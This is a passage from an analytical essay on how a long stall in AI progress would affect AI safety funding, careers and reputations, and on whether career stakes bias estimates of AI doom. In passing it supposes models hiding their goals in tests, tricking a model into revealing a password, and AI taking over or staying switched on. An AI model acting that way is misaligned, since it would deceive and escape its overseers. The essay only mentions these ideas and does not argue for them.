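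Donors' reasons for giving matter as much as who the donors are. Those who gave because they expected superintelligence in five years would have the strongest reasons to stop, while those who had always worried about the whole century might continue. Each of the two donors who dominated the field before 2026 could also tire of the cause, as people do over thirty years, and would not have to explain the decision to anyone.

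A donor worried about this could sell some AI shares before a stall begins and give the cash to a research group now. That would protect the group if the shares later crashed or the donor had a change of heart. Todd's objection is that selling early could mean giving up a large profit. For a few posts, the cost would be modest. A $5 million endowment earning 3% above inflation would pay $150,000 a year, enough for one researcher to keep studying the control of superintelligence through a thirty-year stall if the investments held up.

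## What a stall would do to careers and reputations

A $5 million endowment could fund one researcher through a thirty-year stall, but donors could not protect the whole field that way. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the organisations it listed had the equivalent of 1,100 people working full time on AI safety and governance, up from 400 in 2022. The count relies on team pages and guesswork, and one commenter suspected that the technical part was 50% to 100% too low. Endowing even 1,100 posts would cost $5.5 billion. In a long stall, most of these people would have to find other work.

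### Who could find other work

How hard that would be depends on the job. The table gives reasonable guesses for a technical stall.

| Kind of work | Loss of income | Skills that would still be useful | Loss of standing | Loss of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Moderate | Most, in security and software reliability | Small | Moderate |
| Safety research at AI companies | Large, because pay includes shares | Most, in making products reliable | Small | Moderate |
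| Theory of controlling superintelligence | Large | Mathematics and programming | Moderate | Large |
| AI policy | Moderate | Most, in regulating existing AI | Moderate | Moderate |
| Forecasting AI progress | Large | Statistics and research | Large for anyone who gave an early date | Large |
| Campaigning and writing about doom | Large | Campaigning and writing, for other causes | Large | Large |
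| Building more capable AI | Largest of all in dollars | Most, in other software | Large for anyone who promised superintelligence soon | Large |

People who test models would lose their most urgent work, examining each new model before its release. But companies would keep connecting existing models to bank accounts and hospital records, and somebody would have to check what could go wrong. A tester who can trick a model into revealing a password already has the skills for ordinary security work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 technical jobs, about 100 of them at three testing organisations (the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research).

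Another 120 or so worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They could study the models of 2026 for decades, much as biologists have spent decades on one species of worm, though it is unclear whether anyone would pay them to do so.

Theorists who work only on superintelligence would have a harder time. The surviving organisations that the list classes under agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, had only eight people. These theorists could probably find work as programmers. University posts in mathematics or philosophy are scarce, and a hiring committee might not be impressed by ten years of papers on superintelligence if nobody could build it.

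People known only for warning of doom would have the fewest other careers open to them. A campaign organiser can organise for a different cause, but an author whose readers, publishers and interviewers all want to hear about superintelligence can't easily switch to housing policy. Few people are in that position. Organisations classed as advocacy in the list had about 79 posts, 7% of the total, and some of those belong to organisers and office staff unknown to the public. Because the people who give the warnings are so visible, outsiders may overestimate how much of the field would struggle to find other work.

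The loss of purpose is harder to predict. Someone who works long hours because they expect everyone to die should be glad that the danger is further off, and some people in the field say they would happily go back to an easier job, start a family and save for retirement. Others would believe the danger had only been postponed. A researcher who joined at 25 would be 55 by the end of the stall, having spent a whole career preparing for something that never came. That could be worthwhile, as it is for a soldier who never fights a war, but most people would struggle to keep going as their colleagues left.

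People who build AI have the most money to lose. The founders of Mechanize, who include Barnett, could become extremely rich if their plan to automate work succeeds. A stall would end that hope, though they could still get good jobs as engineers. It would also hurt the reputation of any company head who had promised superintelligence within a few years, and make sceptics such as LeCun look wise.

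### The dispute over MIRI's salaries

Much of the argument about whether people's careers and reputations depend on the danger from AI concerns Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. MIRI (2025) says that from 2000 to about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build superintelligence safely, and that it has since concentrated on warning people about the danger.

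Critics point out that MIRI pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. They say that if the two men announced that the risk was very low, donations would stop and both would lose their jobs. They add that experience at MIRI is of little use elsewhere, whereas an engineer who makes AI more capable could easily switch to making it safer.

The salary figures are right. The institute's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page, show that the high pay is recent.

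| Year | MIRI's spending | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.7 million | $112,040 | $66,250 |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | $125,000 | $70,000 |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $149,829 | $129,935 |
| 2022 | $5.3 million | $188,233 | $166,575 |
| 2023 | $6.9 million | $573,477 | $206,615 |
| 2024 | $6.5 million | $599,970 | $236,614 |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled between 2022 and 2023. In 2024 his pay slightly exceeded the $595,907 that MIRI received in donations. The institute could afford this because it was still drawing on the $25.8 million donors had given it in 2021. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 28 employees for 2024, so most of the payroll went to people who are not publicly known.

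Defenders reply that these people could earn as much or more elsewhere. Soares was an engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined MIRI. Safety researchers at OpenAI can start on salaries of $310,000 to $460,000, with valuable shares on top. One of Mechanize's founders, who has every reason to enjoy the criticism of MIRI, thinks Yudkowsky could easily find another job that paid $600,000. The same point came up when Yudkowsky earned far less. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's early tax filings, judged that he could make "a fair amount more" as a software developer. (MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.)

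Critics reply that AI company salaries are a fair comparison only for people those companies would hire, and that MIRI pays extremely well by the standards of charities or universities. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report a related criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had backgrounds in technical AI research. People without that background would have fewer job offers than Soares.

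Both sides are comparing salaries during a boom. In a stall, AI companies would have less reason to compete for researchers, so MIRI's staff could lose their donors and their best alternative employers in the same few years. Soares could return to ordinary software engineering. Yudkowsky could write for his large audience, but few employers would pay $600,000 to someone who had become famous for warning about a machine that had not been built. The defence is a good answer to the charge that these people took the job for the money, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what would happen to them in a stall.

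The critics imagine Yudkowsky and Soares losing their donors because they change their minds, but in a stall the donors could leave while the two men still believed their book. Changing their minds also might not ruin them. Campos and Schiff describe how the institute was founded to speed up the creation of artificial general intelligence and turned to its dangers in 2005. It survived that change and its later turn from research to public warnings, though neither involved telling donors that there was little to worry about. Yudkowsky has also said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

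MIRI could last a few years without new donations. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve, before any new gifts, and to spend about $8 million in 2026, according to MIRI (2025). Its fundraiser that winter raised only $3.4 million of its $6 million target, but MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The total is about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at the 2026 rate. About half of it came from those two gifts, so jobs at MIRI depend more on what a few rich people think than on public fear of AI.

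### Being wrong in public

How much a stall should hurt someone's reputation depends on what they predicted. Irving, who expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, would be clearly wrong by 2030. Christiano's 50% estimate was conditional on human-level AI, so a stall would leave it untested. Maria, who gave superintelligence a one-in-four chance by 2040, would have been right that it probably wouldn't arrive by then.

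In practice, members of the public who remember many experts warning of extinction would not look up which of them gave a date, so Maria's 20% might embarrass her as much as Irving's forecast embarrassed him. People who were cautious in 2026 would lose some credibility because others were not.

A stall would damage policy work first. Many people who worry about AI doom have taken jobs in or near governments and AI companies, hoping to influence decisions from the inside. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post from before the events of 2026, argues that a crash would end this "inside game". Advisers who got their jobs because officials expected AI to become extremely powerful would no longer have anything officials wanted. People would "dismiss and ridicule" anyone who still talked about the risks of powerful AI.

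According to the post, the inside game was already failing, and one example was the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. The renaming is now evidence against that claim, because officials would accept security as a reason to test AI even in a stall. Policy staff who could describe their work as addressing hacking, fraud or unreliable software would probably keep their jobs. Those who had talked only about extinction would have a harder time, as would anyone hoping to pass a law aimed at superintelligence.

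But the post mainly presents a crash as the best opportunity that critics of AI companies are likely to get. Executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against companies they had praised, and investors' losses would add to public anger about AI. The post argues that campaigning then would be better than waiting for a disaster, which might kill many people and still fail to change the law.

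Several commenters doubted it. One expected Microsoft or another giant to buy any AI company that failed, and people to keep using the same products under a new name. This commenter thought only investors would be outraged, and they are used to losing bets. Another pointed out that AI companies can cut their spending on training at short notice, while the owners of half-empty data centres would have to rent out computing power cheaply, so the AI companies might survive quite comfortably. The post's author conceded that this was a solid point, but replied that artists, privacy campaigners, some Christians and the families of people targeted by deepfakes were already angry about AI, whatever happened to investors.

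If the author is right, most of the people who gain from a crash will not be those who warn about superintelligence. The post proposes funding a movement outside AI safety, because the field is insular and has few people who can build coalitions or lead civil disobedience. Artists who want payment for their work would have a stronger case when AI companies are weak, but campaigners would find it harder to argue for a ban on superintelligence if nobody seemed able to build it. The two groups could work together for a while, but the anger would fade long before a thirty-year stall ended, and any laws they won would probably deal with harms from existing AI.

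### If a treaty caused the stall

A halt would change much of this, because many of these people had asked for one. Campaigners could say they had won, and their donors might give more for a time, since a new treaty needs defending.

Enforcing a stall would also create jobs, because somebody would have to count chips, inspect data centres and investigate rumours of secret training runs. Inspectors wouldn't need to have a high P(doom) or any other opinion about doom. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate their medium-range missiles, the United States set up a new body, the On-Site Inspection Agency, to carry out inspections and escort Soviet inspectors. People who test AI models could do similar work, and so could some of MIRI's staff. In its tax filing for 2024, MIRI lists a paper on ways to verify international agreements about AI development among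 its publications.

A stall imposed by law would end the work of engineers who build frontier models. They would know better than anyone what an illegal training run looks like, so a sensible inspectorate would try to hire them.

Credit for a halt might not last. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, calls arms control diplomacy "the greatest unacknowledged success story of the Cold War". He spent his career in that field, so he is hardly neutral, but few people do feel grateful for a war that did not happen. Twenty years into a halt, voters who had never seen a dangerous AI would ask why their parents had banned something that might cure diseases. If the ban had worked, its supporters would have no disaster to point to.

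### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 problem is the clearest case of this difficulty. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies hired many programmers to fix them, and common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. Very little went wrong when the date came.

Many people decided that it had been a false alarm. Programmers disagreed, and a quarter of a century later both sides still have a case. Italy and several other countries had prepared much less than the United States and Britain, and they had little trouble either. Programmers answered that those countries relied less on old computer systems and could use repairs that software makers had already paid for. They also pointed to real failures. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women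 and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome.

Careers suffered less than reputations. The programmers had ordinary skills and moved on to ordinary work, although the dotcom crash soon made that harder. John Koskinen, who ran the US government's preparations, later became head of its tax service. Peter de Jager, whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" made him the best-known voice on the subject, kept speaking and consulting on how organisations manage change. Even Ed Yourdon, whose book *Time Bomb 2000* told families how to prepare for long disruptions, went back to writing and consulting about software. He had been a respected author on programming for decades before the book, whereas someone who has worked only on AI doom would have no earlier reputation to go back to.

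After a worldwide AI halt, it would be even harder to tell whether the halt had prevented a disaster or the alarm had been false. Italy at least gave people something to compare with. If the halt held everywhere, no country would have built superintelligence, so nobody could check what happens to a country that does.

### Two AI winters

AI researchers have been through long disappointments before, which they call AI winters. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, the military's research agency cancelled a grant to Carnegie Mellon University for speech recognition, worth about $3 million a year.

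British funding returned in 1983 with the government's Alvey programme, which spent about £350 million on computing, including AI. By then some researchers had left, including Hinton, who finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble getting funding in Britain and moved to America.

The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying thousands of hand-written rules. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from around 5,000 in the mid-1980s to perhaps 2,000 in the early 1990s.

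During earlier AI winters, many researchers renamed their work. They called it machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems, and avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had begun to make people sound like dreamers. People who study AI risk could do the same in a stall. An expert on controlling superintelligence might become an expert on software assurance and continue much of the same research.

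The AI winters were milder than a thirty-year stall would be, because AI kept improving slowly throughout. Researchers also had more job security than most people in AI safety have now. Many held permanent university posts, so they could keep working on unfashionable ideas while their grants shrank. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun stayed with neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up on the approach. A nonprofit researcher on a two-year grant would not have that choice. In a stall, researchers with university jobs would be more likely to stay in the field, whether or not their research was better.

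### Nuclear policy after the Cold War and after MacArthur

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison in another way, because people who work on them also worry about a catastrophe that has not happened. About a million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982. When the Cold War ended, the danger seemed to recede and the mass movement shrank.

Government work held up much better. In 1991 Congress authorised $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. After the United States stopped test explosions in 1992, its weapons laboratories began keeping old warheads reliable without tests, and by the late 1990s the government was spending more than $4 billion a year on that. The designers kept their jobs even though they had lost their main activity. So a halt can preserve jobs for both the people who build a dangerous technology and the people who inspect it,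 while the campaigners leave the field.

Private donors continued to support a small community of experts, but then the largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, left. It had backed their work for more than 40 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. In February 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave after a last round of grants in 2023, according to its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*.

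*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) quantifies the loss. Toma had led the funders' association, so she knew the figures but also had an interest in attracting new donors.

| Private money for nuclear issues | Per year |
|---|---|
| Total before MacArthur left | $47 million |
| MacArthur's share | $15 million |
| Expected from a new donor, Longview Philanthropy | $10 million |
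| Expected total after 2023 | $42 million |

The field was expected to lose a tenth of its private funding, rather than the roughly one third it would have lost without Longview. Toma still had "very high confidence" that a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain would follow, because MacArthur had given large, flexible grants over several years, and some organisations had few other major funders.

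Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that it was losing $335,000 a year from MacArthur, or 28% of its budget of about $1.2 million. The grant was the Center's largest, and he asked individual donors to fill the gap. In November 2026 the Center was still publishing about nuclear weapons and taking on interns.

MacArthur stopped funding nuclear work even though nuclear danger was growing. Toma, writing four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, listed five ways in which it had grown since 2015. If a donor can leave a cause while the danger is rising, one could certainly leave AI safety twenty years into a stall. AI safety is also more vulnerable to the loss of a major donor. MacArthur gave about a third of the private money for nuclear issues, and a new donor soon replaced most of it. AI safety has one funder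 far larger than the others, and few new donors would want to enter the field after a stall.

### AI-risk work before the boom

The closest precedent for a stall is the field's early history, between 2000 and about 2012, when few people expected rapid progress in AI and hardly anyone funded work on its dangers.

Karnofsky (2011) interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and published his notes. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It paid Yudkowsky $80,000, another full-time researcher $36,000, and some of its visiting fellows $1,500 a month plus room and board. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The tax filings that ProPublica collects show higher spending of $644,669 for 2010, about a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2024.

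*SIAI* calculated that the institute's savings would not cover a full year of expenses, and noted that the institute had reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. Three donors had given the institute a total of $323,000 in 2007.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, was just as small. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

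Neither organisation could support itself on AI risk work alone. Sandberg, who worked at the Oxford institute, recalls that the staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve thinking. AI became a main focus only around 2010, after the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing grew too long and became a separate book, *Superintelligence*. At the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky was writing books about rational thinking, and the president was planning an expert panel to make sense of the research on diet and nutrition.

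Outsiders were not impressed by the institute. Karnofsky agreed with several of its most controversial views, but he told its staff that he saw few impressive achievements and declined to endorse it. He later helped found Open Philanthropy, which became the field's biggest funder, so the people who kept working while money was scarce did eventually persuade someone who could fund the field.

For a long time, few people did research on existential risk from AI. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* recalled at most 30 in 2015. The estimated total for 2025 is 1,100, but that also includes policy staff and people who work on more ordinary problems.

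A long stall would probably not shrink the field quite that much. If grantmakers began with $300 million a year and cut it by 95%, they would still spend $15 million a year, enough to pay 100 people $150,000 each. The cut would be a disaster for the other thousand people, but the remaining budget would be more than twenty times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010, without adjusting for inflation. Governments and companies would also pay for some security and reliability work.

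The early years also suggest that the hundred would be people who thought the danger important even when it seemed distant, and who would accept low pay to work on it. Some would have secure university posts and write about AI alongside other subjects, as Bostrom and Sandberg did. Few would be testers, because testers could earn more elsewhere.

In one respect, a stall would be harder on people than the comparison suggests. Most people who joined in 2005 were young, had never known anything better and could hope that the field would grow. Someone who joined in 2023 and lost a well-paid job in 2030 might have children and a mortgage, and would have watched the field fail in public. Yudkowsky lived on $80,000 before he was famous. To stay through a stall, he would have to return to a modest income at an age when most people are saving for retirement, and defend a prediction that strangers laughed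 at.

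## Whether stakes shape the estimates

Anyone who would lose an income and a reputation in a stall has a motive to believe that no stall is coming, but that doesn't make them biased. People who work on AI doom may have reached their estimates before taking the jobs, or the jobs may have pushed their estimates up. Engineers and investors who think the danger is negligible have motives too, so any test for bias should apply to both sides.

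### Two explanations for the same numbers

People who work on AI doom give much higher estimates of the risk than people who don't. The gap could come from selection, if people who already think the risk is high choose to work on it, or equally well from incentives, if having a stake changes what people believe or say.

Suppose that of 10,000 people who could do safety research, 1,000 put the risk of doom at 30% and the rest put it at 3%. If 200 of the worried people and 45 of the others take jobs in the field, the field's median estimate is 30%, ten times the median of the people it recruits from, though nobody has changed their mind. If a lottery fills the 245 jobs instead, about 25 of the winners start at 30% and 220 at 3%. If 175 of those 220 gradually adopt their worried colleagues' estimate, the field again has 200 people at 30% and 45 at 3%.

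A survey of the field would give the same result in both cases. Other evidence could separate them.

| Evidence | Selection predicts | An incentive effect predicts | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from before the career | Already high | Lower, then rising in the job | Some people may already have hoped for the career |
| Estimates after leaving | Still high | Falling | People may leave because they changed their minds |
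| Random assignment to the career | No difference between those who got the jobs and those who didn't | Higher estimates among those who got them | Nobody has tried it with AI safety |

Few people wrote down a probability of doom before they took a job in the field, so most of the evidence about AI comes from what people said at the time without giving a probability, or from comparing groups with different stakes.

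A stake can also change what people say without changing what they believe. A researcher might privately think the risk is 5% and tell donors 20%. An early record of worry helps little in detecting that kind of exaggeration, but an anonymous survey or a resignation that involves sacrifice can help more.

### What happens when roles are random

The best evidence that stakes can change beliefs comes from a mock lawsuit. In the early 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave 160 students the same 27 pages from a real Texas case, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They paired the students and randomly made one of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before the pairs negotiated over a small sum of real money, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded and named a fair settlement.

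On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher. The students had not chosen their sides, so selection cannot explain the gap. They were probably not just posturing either, because their guesses were private and accurate ones earned a bonus.

In a follow-up published in 1995, the researchers told some pairs their roles only after they had read the papers. Guesses differed by about $6,900 in those pairs and by about $18,600 in pairs who knew their roles from the start. The students seem to have been biased mainly in how they read the evidence. Warning them about this bias did not help, because they assumed it would affect the other side.

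The order matters for AI safety too. Someone who is convinced by the argument for AI doom as a student and then looks for a job in the field is like the students who learned their roles late. The job can't have biased their first reading of the argument, but it could bias every later reading, and a researcher with ten years in the field has seen most of the evidence while holding the job. When a model behaves well in a test, for example, someone whose work assumes that the model may be hiding its goals could dismiss the result too easily.

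A gap of $14,527 in a claim for $100,000 can't be converted into percentage points in an estimate of doom. A stake could have more influence on estimates about AI, because the evidence is more ambiguous than the papers in a traffic case and no judge will announce the answer. It could also have less, because the students had only a few minutes to think and no reputation for good judgement to protect.

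Medicine provides evidence about professionals with large sums at stake. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two thirds of the manufacturers' studies would.

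The manufacturers' studies did at least as well on the usual quality checks, so poor methods did not seem to explain the difference. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

Some of this could be selection, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But in 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed studies that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. Of the studies that a manufacturer had paid for, 90% favoured that manufacturer's drug. Selection is a poor explanation for this result, because rival drugs cannot all be better than each other.

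People who study AI risk make similar choices when they decide which scenario to write up and which alarming test result to publicise. Patients' outcomes limit what researchers can conclude from a drug study, while an estimate of doom by 2100 has no such check. But the companies in the review were selling the product under test, and a researcher at a nonprofit rarely has as much at stake in one result. The lawsuit and the drug studies make it plausible that incentives affect AI estimates, but they don't show by how much.

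### The forecasting tournament

The 2022 tournament that led to the study by Rosenberg and colleagues brought together people with different stakes. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or other dangers. Its results on AI were:

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
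| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. A critic could say the experts need AI to be important. But superforecasters also have reputations to protect, which they earned partly by not expecting dramatic change too soon.

Estimates for other dangers offer a better clue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological dangers. An AI researcher gains nothing from a fear of nuclear war, so if the same people worry more about everything, some of the gap must come from their general view of the world. People with that view may be more likely to choose to study catastrophes.

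The makeup of the expert group also suggests selection. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement said that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, they already differed from typical experts before they were asked about AI.

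Money had little visible effect during the tournament. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, and few people changed their minds. A career could still have an effect, because along with a salary it brings colleagues and years of reading on one side of the question.

When the institute asked ordinary people for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less. Even so, a modest effect of stakes would be hard to detect in estimates that depend so much on how the question is worded.

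In 2025 the organisers checked the forecasts that had come due. Both the AI experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. If a stake in AI's importance had made the experts exaggerate its progress, we would expect them to have overestimated it. Four of the questions covered tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved on these four, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, which AI reached in 2025, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%.

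This is good evidence against the idea that AI experts were hyping the technology in 2022, but much weaker evidence about doom. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on the early questions had no clear connection with how much danger a person expected. Being right about mathematics tests also doesn't show that someone is right about whether an AI would try to take over.

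### What the surveys can separate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Most of them have no stake in doom. Many make their living from improving AI, and strict laws against dangerous AI could cost them money. Yet *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 2024 round of the survey, reports that more than half of respondents gave doom at least a 10% chance. Alexander adds that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation and that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

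Critics question whether the people who answered were typical. The 2023 survey, which used almost the same methods, had a response rate of 15%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to asking about extinction in this way and to the survey's links with effective altruism. Those links may give the project itself a stake in high numbers.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of these objections well. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and payments encouraged people with no interest in the subject to take part. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. A career in AI safety is unlikely to have biased people who had barely thought about the subject. People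 in industry and academia both had medians of at least 5%, so working in industry does not seem to have led people to dismiss the danger either.

The survey could still overstate how many researchers are worried. In 2023 about 40% gave extinction or something similarly bad a chance of at least 10%. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others. The true share would then be

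(0.40 / 3) / (0.40 / 3 + 0.60) ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. That would be a large error, but it would still leave thousands of AI researchers with serious worries and no job that depends on them. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

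A low response rate matters more in Field's survey, which had 111 respondents out of about 1,090 people he emailed. He asked them to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. For "Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated", the average scores were:

| Group | People in group | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | 10 | 1.57 |
| Academics | 73 | 3.27 |
| Industry | 18 | 3.57 |

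An incentive effect would produce this order. But with only 18 participants from industry, the difference between industry and academia is small enough to be chance. The safety researchers clearly differ from the others, but most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey. Such fellowships often take people who are trying to enter the field, so selection probably explains their views more than years of dependence on a salary.

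Field prefers a different explanation, that many AI experts are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The worry could also come before the familiarity, since people who are already concerned have more reason to look up the theory.

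*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides the clearest example of selection without much of a stake. It describes a survey of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of doom was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Harvard question was about AI that develops "unimpeded" and AI had advanced since 2023. Still, the attendees were more worried than the concerned experts whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied, even though few people in a public audience earn a living from AI doom.

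### People who worried before it paid

Some people were warning about AI long before the warnings could have made them rich. When Yudkowsky's institute turned to AI's dangers in 2005, it went against the purpose its first donors had funded, so a wish to please them is unlikely to explain the change. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had little money for work on those dangers.

Dario Amodei is the most useful case because his stake later became large. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei and Yudkowsky about strategy on AI risk. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, when he was an OpenAI employee, he said that he worked mainly on safety and that he worried about an arms race between companies.

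Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds late in life. After decades developing neural networks, they began warning about them in 2023. Their earlier work gave them reason to want the technology to turn out well. Alexander counts them as experts without ties to a big AI company. That description fits Hinton less well, since he had worked at Google for ten years before he resigned, but his stake there would have encouraged him to play the danger down.

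These histories make it unlikely that money created the belief, but they don't rule out a later effect. Someone might have thought in 2013 that superintelligence could kill everyone, privately put the chance at 5%, and then drifted up to 25% among colleagues who kept agreeing. AI also improved a lot in that time, which is a legitimate reason to raise an estimate. Without estimates from both dates and a way to account for what people learned in between, nobody can tell how much of a rise came from the evidence.

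The famous early cases are also a selected group. Anyone who worried in 2005 and stopped worrying by 2010 probably moved to other work, and nobody quotes them now.

### Resignations, lost shares and calls for a halt

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise not to criticise it. He refused, although according to Alexander this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the demand and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic in September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years helping to build models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his career depended on AI getting better.

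People seldom give up a fortune over a danger they have made up, so the resignations are strong evidence that both men meant what they said. The resignations are much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because sincere people can be mistaken and can become attached to their mistakes.

Resigning can also bring rewards. Coxon's post had been viewed 24.1 million times when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) appeared the next day. Kokotajlo now leads a nonprofit that publishes forecasts, and his warnings have made him far better known than his work at OpenAI did. Neither could have been sure of these rewards in advance. Alexander says dozens of others have left AI companies to warn about the danger, and most of the public could not name any of them. Keeping the shares would have been a better bet for someone who mainly wanted money or fame.

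Kokotajlo's new job changes how to read what he says now, because his current estimate of about 80% supports the organisation that pays him. His refusal in 2024 shows that he was sincere then, when speaking out threatened to cost him money. There is no sign that the new job has changed his mind, but his refusal came too early to rule that out.

Resignations also give a biased picture of what company employees think, because people who consider the risk low have no reason to resign in protest. Estimates from people who stay are a useful check. Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he gave an estimate above 10%. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both work on safety, which gives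 them some reason to see danger, but their employers would lose money if the public took the danger seriously enough to stop the companies. More than half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave similar figures.

Coxon also claimed that public statements have the opposite bias and understate people's fears. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check those conversations. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* noticed a smaller example in their own behavior: they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of powerful AI to people who might be put off by high ones. Another commenter doubted that this was common, because people would then give higher numbers in anonymous surveys, and three earlier ones had produced fairly low numbers. The pressure to sound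 reasonable is real, but nobody has shown that it lowers estimates across the field.

Campaigners for a halt are also hard to explain if the warnings are motivated by the speakers' own jobs. If PauseAI and MIRI got what they want, AI would stop improving and much of their own work would be finished. Coxon's former colleagues who build frontier models would lose even more. Yet *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI.

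This argument is limited too, because a campaign that seems unlikely to succeed soon can support its staff for years, and a dramatic demand may raise more money than a modest one. If a halt did come, campaigners would get some of the credit and perhaps jobs enforcing it. Asking for a halt is therefore fairly good evidence that someone believes in the danger, but it requires giving up much less than resigning does.

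### People who gain from low estimates

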